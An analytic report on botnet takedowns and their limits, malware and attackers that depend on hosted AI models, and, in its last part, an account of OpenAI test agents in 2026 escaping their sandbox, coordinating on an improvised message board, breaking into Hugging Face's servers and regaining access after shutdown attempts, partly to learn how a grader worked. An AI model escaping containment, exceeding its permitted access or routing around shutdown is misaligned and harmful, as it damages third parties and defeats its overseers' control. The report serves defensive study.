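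Starting in August 2024, the FBI obtained nine warrants for machines in the United States. By the time the last one expired on January 3, 2025, the FBI had deleted the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

These figures are only roughly comparable with Sekoia's, because IP addresses do not correspond exactly to computers. But they are much smaller than the 90,000 addresses that made contact each day, so many machines probably stayed infected. A command sent over the internet also cannot clean an unplugged USB drive, which may infect the next computer someone plugs it into.

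### Deleting software from a stranger's computer

A removal command changes a computer without its owner's permission, and usually the owner does not know the malware is there. The main argument for sending one is that other methods leave victims at risk. Conficker's defenders had to block domain names indefinitely because they could not clean the machines, and PlugX's victims remained exposed to anyone who controlled one IP address. The owners had not removed PlugX despite years of public reports about it.

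Critics doubted that such removals were legal. *Emotet reportedly uninstalls itself on April 25, 2021*, a post on the German technology blog BornCity, argued that the Emotet uninstaller appeared to fall under the German offence of computer sabotage because it altered the victim's system. Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, praised the operation but warned that privacy advocates might come to see such actions as "potentially intrusive and unwarranted".

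He also warned that a removal could damage a computer in unforeseen ways. According to TechTarget, analysts at the security company Malwarebytes found a minor fault in the Emotet uninstaller, which tried and failed to move the malware's file. The fault does not seem to have harmed anyone, but it shows that code the police run on other people's computers can malfunction.

Over ten years, US authorities became more willing to intervene directly. In the Gameover Zeus operation, they redirected infected machines' traffic and said they never accessed the contents of victims' computers. For Emotet, the FBI worked with foreign police, who placed the replacement file on servers in their own countries. In 2023, according to the US Department of Justice, the FBI itself instructed machines infected with Qakbot, "in the United States and elsewhere", to download an uninstaller.

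Before deleting PlugX, the FBI got a judge's approval and tested the commands to check that they would not affect a computer's legitimate functions or collect its contents. These steps largely answer the objections about authority and damage, but not the one about consent. The FBI arranged for internet providers to notify the computers' owners, but the notices came only after the deletions had finished. A US warrant also does not settle what is lawful in other countries, and legal doubts may be one reason why only ten of the 22 interested countries removed the malware.

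Blocking domain names is less intrusive, but it can also harm bystanders. Conficker's algorithm sometimes produced names that already had legitimate owners. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, which had to redirect it before millions of infected machines tried to connect on March 13, 2009. If the working group could not establish that a site was legitimate, the registry or registrar took it down. A few owners complained, and the group promptly restored their sites. The Rendon Group calls these takedowns essential to containing the botnet but acknowledges that some might question the authority for them, since no regulator oversaw them.

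### How the cost rose

Each dependency that a botnet's designers removed made the botnet harder to stop. In the PlugX botnet, every machine relied on one fixed address, so a single company could take control for a few dollars. Countering the first domain names that Conficker generated required the cooperation of a handful of registries, and countering its longer lists required cooperation across more than 100 countries. Taking down Emotet's hundreds of servers required coordinated police action in eight countries. Gameover Zeus had no central server, and stopping it required court orders, police in more than ten countries and extensive help from companies.

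Decentralized botnets did not always take more parties to shut down. Sality had no central server, yet its takedown involved police in fewer countries than Emotet's. The difficulty with Sality was mostly technical, because CrowdStrike had to understand the botnet's communications well enough to join its network. The comparison is rough because the botnets differed in size and period, and most of these operations have no published costs.

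Cleaning the infected machines required many parties, even when a single party could cut them off. Sekoia bought PlugX's address on its own, but removing the malware required the agreement of courts or national authorities in each country. Owners could have cleaned or switched off their own computers without permission, but in Conficker's case millions of them would have had to act separately, and most did not know that their computers were infected.

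## Measurements of takedowns and of botnets without a central server

Most accounts of takedowns come from the people who carried them out, and each covers one botnet. According to *Revisiting Takedowns* (2014), a USENIX conference session announcement, only a handful of recent takedowns could be objectively evaluated and judged a success. A basic obstacle is that a botnet's machines are hard to count, both before and after a takedown.

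### Counting infected machines

The Torpig botnet stole bank and credit card details. Like Conficker, it computed domain names from the date, but it tried only a few at a time, starting with one name for the week under .com, .net and .biz. Its controllers did not buy all the weekly names in advance. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes how the researchers bought the .com and .net names for the three weeks starting January 25, 2009. The infected machines then reported to the researchers.

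The researchers sent each machine only an acknowledgement, because without a valid reply it would have moved on to the .biz domain, which the criminals already owned. The researchers could have tried to stop some of the theft by sending an empty list of target banks, but they feared unforeseen effects on critical computers, such as a hospital server. After ten days, the controllers used a separate channel to install a new version of Torpig that computed different domain names, and the researchers lost control.

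In those ten days, 1,247,642 IP addresses contacted the researchers' server. Each copy of Torpig also sent an identifier computed from the machine's hard disk, so the researchers could count machines as well. They found 182,800, about a seventh as many as the addresses. Internet providers often give a customer a new address, and one machine had 694 of them during the study.

The error also varied by country. Germany had about 13 addresses for each infected machine and the United States about three. A count of addresses would have put Germany far ahead, although it had fewer than half as many infected machines as the United States. Shared connections had the opposite effect and made the count too low. On one set of private networks, 9,336 machines used only 2,753 public addresses.

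Counting addresses over shorter periods gave a better estimate of the number of machines. Machines infected with Torpig contacted its server every 20 minutes, so the number of addresses seen in any one hour was almost the same as the number of machines. The botnet's size also depends on whether the count includes only machines online at the same time or every machine infected over a longer period. About 49,000 machines were typically online at once, roughly a quarter of all those infected during the ten days.

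Stone-Gross and colleagues believe that many published botnet sizes are too high because they come from counting IP addresses, and they mention the millions reported for Conficker as an example of this method. Dividing those figures by seven would not correct them, because the ratio of addresses to infected machines depends on the countries, the internet providers and how often the malware makes contact.

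A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server where researchers can count infected machines as they connect. In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues compared two other methods on live botnets in November 2012. A crawler requests an infected machine's list of contacts, then requests those contacts' lists, and so on. A sensor joins the network and waits for infected machines to contact it.

In the larger of two Sality networks, the crawler found 22,351 addresses in 24 hours and the sensor found 912,090. Only 8,244 of the crawler's addresses answered, less than 1% of the sensor's total. Most infected machines are behind routers or firewalls that block incoming connections, so they can contact a sensor but a crawler cannot reach them. In ZeroAccess, a botnet whose machines also list contacts that cannot be reached, the sensors found only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many addresses as the crawlers.

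Sensors count IP addresses, which can outnumber the infected machines. In the peer-to-peer Zeus botnet, the sensor recorded about 193,000 addresses but only about 140,000 machine identifiers. A botnet's published size is therefore hard to interpret without the counting method.

### What takedowns left standing

In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) examined whether takedowns had removed all of a botnet's control infrastructure. They built a program that starts with the domains in a court order and searches old DNS records for other domains that pointed to the same servers. It then selects the domains that known malware contacts or that have a poor reputation. It also runs the malware in a laboratory and simulates the loss of its domains or servers to see what the malware does next.

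They applied this to three Microsoft operations, with mixed results:

- When Microsoft took down the Kelihos spam botnet in September 2011, lookups of the listed domains stopped at once, and the few malware-linked domains it had missed soon stopped working too. But the malware had a peer-to-peer backup, and new versions of Kelihos soon appeared.
- In the March 2012 action against Zeus botnets, Microsoft redirected more domains than the court order listed. It also appears to have taken some from another defender's sinkhole.
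- In September 2012 Microsoft took over the name server for 3322.org, whose subdomains served a botnet called Nitol. Related domains with known links to malware received about 14 times as many daily lookups as the ones that Microsoft sinkholed. Microsoft's name server kept answering lookups for the subdomains it had not sinkholed, so suspect domains got a more reliable service than before.

The researchers also examined 45 botnets that were active in April 2013 and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them through domain names alone. Of the other three, two generated new domain names and one had a peer-to-peer backup. The paper's text describes all 42 as having no contingency plan, but its table shows that 17 of them had a limited list of spare domains, which defenders would have to seize at the same time.

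This suggests that Conficker and Gameover Zeus were unusual, and that most botnet builders had not prepared for a thorough takedown. But the 45 botnets came from the files of one security company, Damballa, where one of the researchers worked. Nobody tested the prediction by taking them all down.

The method has other weaknesses. It uses DNS lookups as a stand-in for victims, but one machine may make many lookups, and cached answers can hide others. The researchers also had no independent list of a botnet's domains, so they checked their results against domains that their own program had flagged. Finally, a wider search catches more innocent sites. In the 3322.org case, the full set of domains that shared servers with the botnet drew 655 times as many lookups as the sinkholed domains, so blocking them all could have cut off many bystanders.

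### Why a network without a centre is harder to stop

If defenders remove one machine from a peer-to-peer botnet, orders still travel through the rest. To stop the botnet, defenders have to change the contact lists on most of the machines, including many that they cannot reach directly.

Rossow and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this design. The machines have to cooperate with unknown machines, because infected computers join and leave all the time; Zeus gained up to 25,000 a day. They also cannot securely check whether an unknown machine is genuine, since that would require a trusted central authority, which a self-organising network lacks. Defenders can therefore join the network and try to replace the machines' contacts with sinkholes. Signed commands do not prevent this, because the signature protects only the commands, not the list of contacts.

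The researchers tested such attacks on the four peer-to-peer botnet families then active. Kelihos and ZeroAccess were fairly easy to disrupt. Sality was difficult because its machines kept contacts that had proved reliable. The peer-to-peer Zeus was difficult because a machine that had received no update for a week would look for new contacts, if necessary through generated domain names, so defenders would also need help from several domain registries. Defenders eventually disrupted Zeus in 2014, but not Sality until 2026.

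ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived of these botnets even though it was relatively easy to disrupt. A botnet can evidently survive for years because nobody has made the effort to stop it, so its age is weak evidence of how hard it is to disrupt. The tests were prototypes rather than full takedowns. For example, the researchers tried to cut off only single machines and did not try to split a whole network.

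### What police action did to the number of attacks

A takedown can disconnect every infected machine and still reduce crime only briefly if the criminals start again. Researchers have measured this best for booters, websites that charge perhaps $10 to $20 a month to flood a target with junk traffic. Many of the targets are people playing online games. Only some booters use botnets, but police close booters in much the same way as botnets, by seizing domains and arresting operators.

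In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues used attack counts from decoy servers, which attackers tried to use to bounce traffic at their victims, and the running totals of attacks that many booters display on their own websites. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly decoy counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the rising trend and the time of year. They found five periods in which attacks fell significantly below the model's prediction, each close to a known event.

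| Event | Estimated fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the case of the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of a Mirai author, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

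Collier and colleagues conclude that broad action works better than closing a single booter. The largest fall in the table followed a court case, but they give the court cases little credit because other events at the time may have disrupted the market and the effect varied widely between countries.

The researchers found the drops in attacks first and matched them to events afterwards, so some matches could be coincidence. The decoys also missed many attacks, recording only a third of those in Webstresser's own logs, though they caught nearly all attacks of certain types.

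Comparing countries gives better evidence of cause. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements, shown only in the UK, warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. After the Webstresser takedown, which Dutch police led, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge.

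Webstresser's closure also took down several smaller booters, which had probably been paying it to carry out their attacks. The December 2018 seizures closed two of the three largest booters and left the third with about 60 per cent of the market. One of the closed booters returned in March under a similar name, and attacks began to grow again.

Four years later, in December 2022, police carried out a larger operation, seizing 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that more than half of the seized sites returned, with a median delay of one day. Their new domains attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors, and attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent. Police seized 13 more domains in a second wave in May 2023. All of those booters came back, typically within two days, and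 the seizures had little effect on attacks.

The overall effect on attack volume lasted about six weeks at most, less than the ten weeks that Collier and colleagues estimated for the much smaller operation of 2018. The two studies used different data, so the comparison does not show that the larger operation worked less well, but despite its size it did not produce a lasting reduction. Online discussions suggest that users felt less safe and that some operators quit. Some of the researchers had helped the police by testing and ranking booters beforehand. This gave Vu and colleagues unusually good data, including records of visits to the seized sites, but it also meant they were assessing an operation they had assisted.

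### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

None of these researchers studied AI agents, so any comparison has to rest on how the two kinds of program work.

AI agents would probably also be hard to count. Torpig's makers happened to give each infected machine a stable identifier, which made the machines easier to count. The provider of a hosted model can count the accounts that use it, but one account may run many agents and one person may hold several accounts. If agents have their own copies of a model, no single company receives all their requests, so whoever shut some of them down might not know how many were left.

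Finding every fallback would be harder with an agent than with a bot. A bot follows fixed code, so Nadji and colleagues could cut off a sample in the laboratory and learn what other copies would do. An agent might try a different replacement each time the test was run, so the test would reveal some of its options but could not produce a complete list. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, agents rebuilt a channel they had lost, as a later section describes.

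The people who ran botnets adapted them after disruptions. Torpig's controllers replaced its domain-generation algorithm after ten days, and booter operators often restored their services within a day. An agent might find a replacement for a lost dependency on its own, so arresting its owner would not necessarily stop it from looking.

A sinkhole would also be less effective against an agent with its own model, which can carry on without new orders. To stop it, defenders would have to take away its computer or the network access its task requires.

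Torpig could spread to many machines because it ran on ordinary people's computers. Few homes have the processors that a large AI model needs, so an agent that runs one has far fewer machines to move to, which helps defenders. This advantage shrinks as smaller models become more capable. It does not apply to an agent that uses a hosted model, which depends on its provider much as an older botnet depended on its central server.

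## Malware and attackers that rely on hosted AI models

Most malware either contains all its code or downloads some of it from its operator. Since about 2023, programmers have written a few programs that instead get code from a hosted AI model while they run. Each request normally must include an API key, a credential the provider uses to identify which account to charge. Defenders can search files for these keys, and the provider can revoke them.

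Malware that gets new code every time it runs is hard to recognise by that code. But its author usually writes the API key and the prompts (the instructions for the model) into the program, where they stay the same. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne describe using this weakness to search VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. Each provider's keys follow a recognisable pattern, and the researchers found more than 6,000 different keys in over 7,000 files.

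Most of these were harmless leaks rather than signs of malware, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The researchers therefore also searched for prompts inside programs and used language models to judge which ones were malicious.

MalTerminal may be the earliest malware that relies on a hosted AI model. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 through an interface that OpenAI shut down in late 2023, so it must have been written before then, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant*. The shutdown disabled any unmodified copy of MalTerminal, probably without OpenAI knowing that the malware existed. Nobody has found evidence that MalTerminal was used in a real attack, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for testing security.

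PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that Google found in June 2025, was designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Its author made it always call the newest release of the model, so that it would keep working when Google retired an older one. But it still depended on a fixed API key and on Google's willingness to serve it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX, and that the malware could not yet break into a network or device.

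### LameHug and PromptLock

LameHug was the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine in 2025. The program was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it got Windows commands from a model, ran them without any check, and sent documents and information about the computer to the attackers' server.

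LameHug used a version of Qwen, an open-weight model that the attackers could have run themselves. Instead, it accessed the model through Hugging Face, which could therefore refuse service. Using an open-weight model removes this shutdown point only if the attacker also supplies the computers to run it.

It is unclear how easily Hugging Face could have used that power. Google thinks LameHug probably used stolen access tokens, which Hugging Face could revoke. But *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) notes that another security company reported no credentials inside the malware, and that nobody has established whether it carried a token or obtained one while running. If it could obtain new tokens, revoking one would have achieved little. The server that received the stolen documents was a separate dependency, which defenders could block with the methods they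 use against other malware.

PromptLock, a research prototype of ransomware, used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss:20b, according to the security company SonicWall. The program therefore did not need a commercial model provider. It contains prompts for each stage of an attack, and the model turns these into scripts that can search, steal and encrypt files.

PromptLock's prompts were still fixed, so defenders could search for them as Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro did. An attacker using a similar program would also need somewhere to run the model. If it ran on the attacker's own server, every infected computer would depend on that server, as in an older botnet. If it ran on the victims' computers, the attack would work only on computers powerful enough to run it. PromptLock shows that ransomware can work without a model provider, but since it is a prototype, it isn't evidence that criminals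 have built ransomware this way.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

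People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. The group's software split most of the remaining work into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and gave them to Claude agents. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates, from the speed and volume of requests, that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

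The agents needed Claude accounts, so Anthropic could stop them by banning those accounts. It banned them as it identified them over the ten days after detection, while still investigating the campaign's extent. Ten days is a long time when agents can break into a system within hours, and the attackers had already been active for some time before Anthropic noticed them.

The bans could not undo the intrusions. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to some networks to other teams, who may not have needed Claude. Anthropic notified the affected organisations, but only they could remove the intruders. Anthropic also could not stop the group from switching to another company's model. The group mostly used freely available hacking tools, which it connected to Claude through an open standard, so switching might not have been very difficult.

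Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. The model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check the results. In 2025 Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published ten months later, describes operations that attacked several victims at once for hours or days with minimal supervision.

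### What account bans reach

A ban is most effective against an attacker who needs the model during the attack, and most of the attackers Anthropic has studied did not. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Finished malware runs without Claude, so banning its author's account prevents the author from using that account to improve it but does not stop the attack.

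A Russian espionage group had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and rebuild any program those products caught. Without a model, the group could no longer repair its malware this quickly, but the copies already on victims' computers would continue to run.

Over the year that Guru and colleagues studied, attackers shifted slightly from writing malware toward using Claude in live operations. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a move from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. These systems make attacks faster, but they constantly call a hosted model, which gives providers more opportunities to interrupt the attacks.

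These reports cannot show what share of attackers the providers stop. Guru and colleagues included only accounts that Anthropic had caught and knew enough about to classify. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the two halves of the year, but they acknowledge better detection may have contributed. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. Google sees more because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins at other companies, but it too can report only the attacks somebody noticed.

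Even a provider that sees every request may not recognise an attack. HONESTCUE, malware that Google found in September 2025, used Gemini to generate code that downloaded and ran a second program. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that the prompt was unlikely to look malicious to anyone who didn't know about the malware that sent it. In the espionage campaign, too, each task looked harmless on its own, and only the sustained activity exposed the group.

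### Stolen keys

Attackers can avoid bans on their own accounts by using someone else's. According to Anthropic's 2026 report, a thief can sell a stolen key or use it at the owner's expense, and the activity appears to be the owner's. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and related organisations entirely on stolen keys, and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a single victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

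Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical misuse. They show that a stolen key can keep working for weeks, but they don't show that most do.

The owner or the provider can revoke a stolen key as easily as any other once someone notices the theft, but the first obvious sign may often be the bill. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that thieves ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some organisations. At others, the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked their access. A spending limit would have cut the thieves off sooner but could also have interrupted the owner's work.

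Stolen keys also make it harder for a provider to identify the attacker. NIK C2, malware that the security company Cisco Talos found in use in October 2026, sends stolen data to OpenAI's models for analysis. If its operator does not supply a key, the malware uses any OpenAI key it finds on the infected computer. OpenAI's records then show only the victim (Mascellino, 2026, *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*). Revoking the key stops these requests but also stops the victim's own programs that use the key. The malware can still steal passwords and lock screens without a model.

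Other malware can receive a replacement key. PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones, uses Gemini to work out where to tap on the screen. It starts with a built-in key, but its operators can send it another through their command and control channel. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concludes that the malware's developers expected defenders to block parts of the system. Defenders would have to cut off both the current key and the channel that delivers new ones to stop PROMPTSPY from using Gemini. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY. The same report describes groups that register accounts in bulk or share a pool of them, so that a ban on one account does little to disrupt them.

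Revocation works only if the key's owner remembers to do it. In May 2026 the company behind LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to AI models, accidentally published a file containing an important key. It noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used the key to begin a break-in and eventually released a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials. Users downloaded this version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

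Revoking a key also fails if the thief can steal its replacement. Anthropic describes fake AI services that persuaded customers to install software that steals credentials. When a customer reset a compromised account, the software on the customer's computer collected the new login. The customer had to clean the computer before a reset would last.

Keys that become public seem to stop working much sooner. Fishbein and a colleague found 647 keys in files on VirusTotal, and about 99.5 per cent of them no longer worked when tested. Fishbein suspects that providers scan VirusTotal for their own keys and revoke them automatically. Many of the files were old, however, so some keys may have expired. The finding is consistent with Anthropic's cases, in which attackers took keys that were still in use and the theft could stay hidden for longer.

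### Models outside the providers' control

Some models that criminals advertise as independent of commercial providers still depend on them. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers presented as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards they had bypassed. The providers of those models could therefore still cut it off.

Other attackers use models on servers that belong to strangers. Many organisations run open-weight models on their own machines and accidentally leave those machines open to anyone on the internet. Fishbein scanned about 4,500 machines and found open installations of every kind of AI server software she examined. She cites earlier research that counted more than 175,000 machines exposing Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. An intruder can use the owner's processors without a key, and the owner usually does not know.

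Fishbein considers these servers the most durable way to get free access to a model, though their models are often weaker than the best commercial ones. The intruder may be able to choose a model without safeguards, and no provider is watching for misuse. Attackers could also rent servers. A later section discusses whether cloud companies should check their customers' identities.

As with a botnet, closing every open server would require thousands of owners to act separately. One criminal operation sells subscriptions to a single gateway that connects customers to many hijacked servers. The gateway makes access more convenient, but it is also a new shutdown point, because taking it down would cut off all its customers at once. The servers behind it would stay open, however, and another seller could connect to them.

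In the cases described here, people set up the attackers' access to models and computers. A later section covers laboratory tests of whether an AI agent could obtain that access without human help.

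## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026

People chose the targets of the attacks in the previous section, but the agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face without being told to. They relied on OpenAI for their model and most of their computing, yet OpenAI did not begin to stop them until July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, is an outside account based on about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

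The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

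The agents sometimes had to install software, so OpenAI let all of them use a package server. This internal machine downloaded software from the internet and stored it.

### The first message board

On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. An internal team noticed both developments around that time.

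On June 26 agents gained administrator rights on the server, and the next day a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still let the run continue, and the incident leaders who dealt with the same server a week later did not know about the message board.

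### The rebuild and the agents' return

Late on July 4, heavy traffic from the agents disabled the package server. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by July 6. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, but agents found others and reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8 (all times here are UTC). By that afternoon they had a new message board on the rebuilt server. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents started two boards that day, several hours apart. The agent that started the second, which became the main one, did not know about the first.

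The Emotet botnet came back because its operators were free to rebuild it, whereas the OpenAI agents restored their channel without human help. Erasing the first board did not change what the research model had already learned. OpenAI had trained the model while that board existed, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on.

Ending a single agent's run would have achieved little, because its discoveries stayed on the board. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the new agent later directed hundreds of others. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

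Most of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the grader would check how they got the answers. Many attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

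### Whose computers the agents used

Early on July 9, agents took control of a container (an isolated environment for running programs) that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. The customer had left the container open to anyone on the internet, according to a statement by Modal's chief technology officer quoted in Willison (2026). Modal's own platform was not compromised.

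The next day an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. On July 11 agents began extracting secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they ran their first commands there. They eventually ran code on 41 of the company's production servers. On some of them, they left a program that checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new instructions every five seconds and uploaded the results, much as a bot reports to its command and control server.

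The agents had used other people's computers before July. On May 26, some of them used leaked credentials to set up relay programs on Hugging Face's hosting service that let them reach other websites. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the later attack.

The agents therefore ran programs on computers that OpenAI did not supply, but the models that decided what those programs should do appear to have stayed on OpenAI's computers. None of the published accounts describes a copy of a model running elsewhere, although OpenAI's technical report does not explicitly rule it out.

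The agents never became self-sufficient because they still depended on a hosted model. The outside machines only gave them more places to act from. If OpenAI had ended every run on July 11, the programs on Hugging Face's servers could have kept checking for instructions, but no agent would have been left to write any.

### Which cuts worked

The two companies cut off the agents in several ways, in most cases without knowing what they were dealing with. The table below draws on accounts by OpenAI and by Wijk and colleagues.

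| Date | What was cut | What the agents did next |
|---|---|---|
| July 5–6 | OpenAI took the package server offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it | Regained internet access and a message board on July 8 |
| July 9 | OpenAI's network controls refused an agent's connection to the internet | Went through the package server instead |
| July 10 | Hugging Face rejected some connections from OpenAI's network as bots | Connected through other computers |
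| July 12 | Many of the agents' runs ended at once, for unknown reasons | The remaining agents continued more slowly |
| July 13 | Hugging Face revoked credentials and cut off access to its network | Lost access to Hugging Face but stayed active inside OpenAI |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI stopped the test runs and blocked new ones | Could not continue the test |

Each cut that failed closed one route but left the agents running. Agents that are still running can look for another route, and hundreds searching at once tend to find one quickly.

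What happened on July 12 comes closest to showing what an earlier shutdown would have done. At about 01:30, a large share of the agents on the board stopped together, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues' analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think an outside process ended these runs but do not know what it was. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face recovered records of 7,677 actions by the agents on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13.

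The agents had also found little of use at Hugging Face by then, which may explain part of the decline. Stopping most of the agents slowed the attack, but the rest still did serious damage. Late on July 12 they joined Hugging Face's private network, and early the next morning they copied some of its source code.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion by revoking the stolen credentials, blocking the agents from its network and asking Modal to remove them from the customer's container. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on July 13. Some agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked. One thought an error message meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

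The harm to Hugging Face's customers was limited. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed.

But Hugging Face could protect only itself. On July 13 agents also obtained a key that let them issue their own administrator credentials for OpenAI's package server. Revoking such credentials one at a time does not work, because whoever has the key can issue more. On July 19 agents running on a different internal model found the key among files left by earlier agents and used it to regain control of the server.

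### The stop that nobody used

Hugging Face could not ask the model's provider to turn it off, because it did not know who the provider was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an autonomous AI attacker but said the model behind it was unknown. The model might have been a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one running on the attacker's own computers.

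OpenAI did not know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 on July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a company store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took full control of one of the underlying machines.

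On July 20 OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

The decisive shutdown point was available throughout. Apart from pausing testing for about two days around the rebuild, OpenAI did not use it until 22 days after the June 27 alert and eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. The delay was nearly eight weeks if counted from the internal team's observation in late May.

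Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found no agent that tried to alert a human, although between three and six briefly considered it. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join in.

Several of Hugging Face's security systems picked up signs of the intrusion, noze reports, but staff did not get an alert that combined these signs and reflected how serious they were. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its system so that a severe alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

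Hugging Face also depended on outside services when it tried to analyse the attack. It sent records of the agents' commands to hosted AI models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to run an open-weight model on its own computers instead. By refusing service, a provider can therefore obstruct the people trying to stop an attack as well as the attacker.

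### How long the full shutdown took

After the test runs were stopped, OpenAI's responders spent the first hours of July 20 removing 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabling 311 storage areas they had used for messages. That day the company also blocked ExploitGym from running and sharply restricted its research systems' access to the internet. It later removed the package server from that environment.

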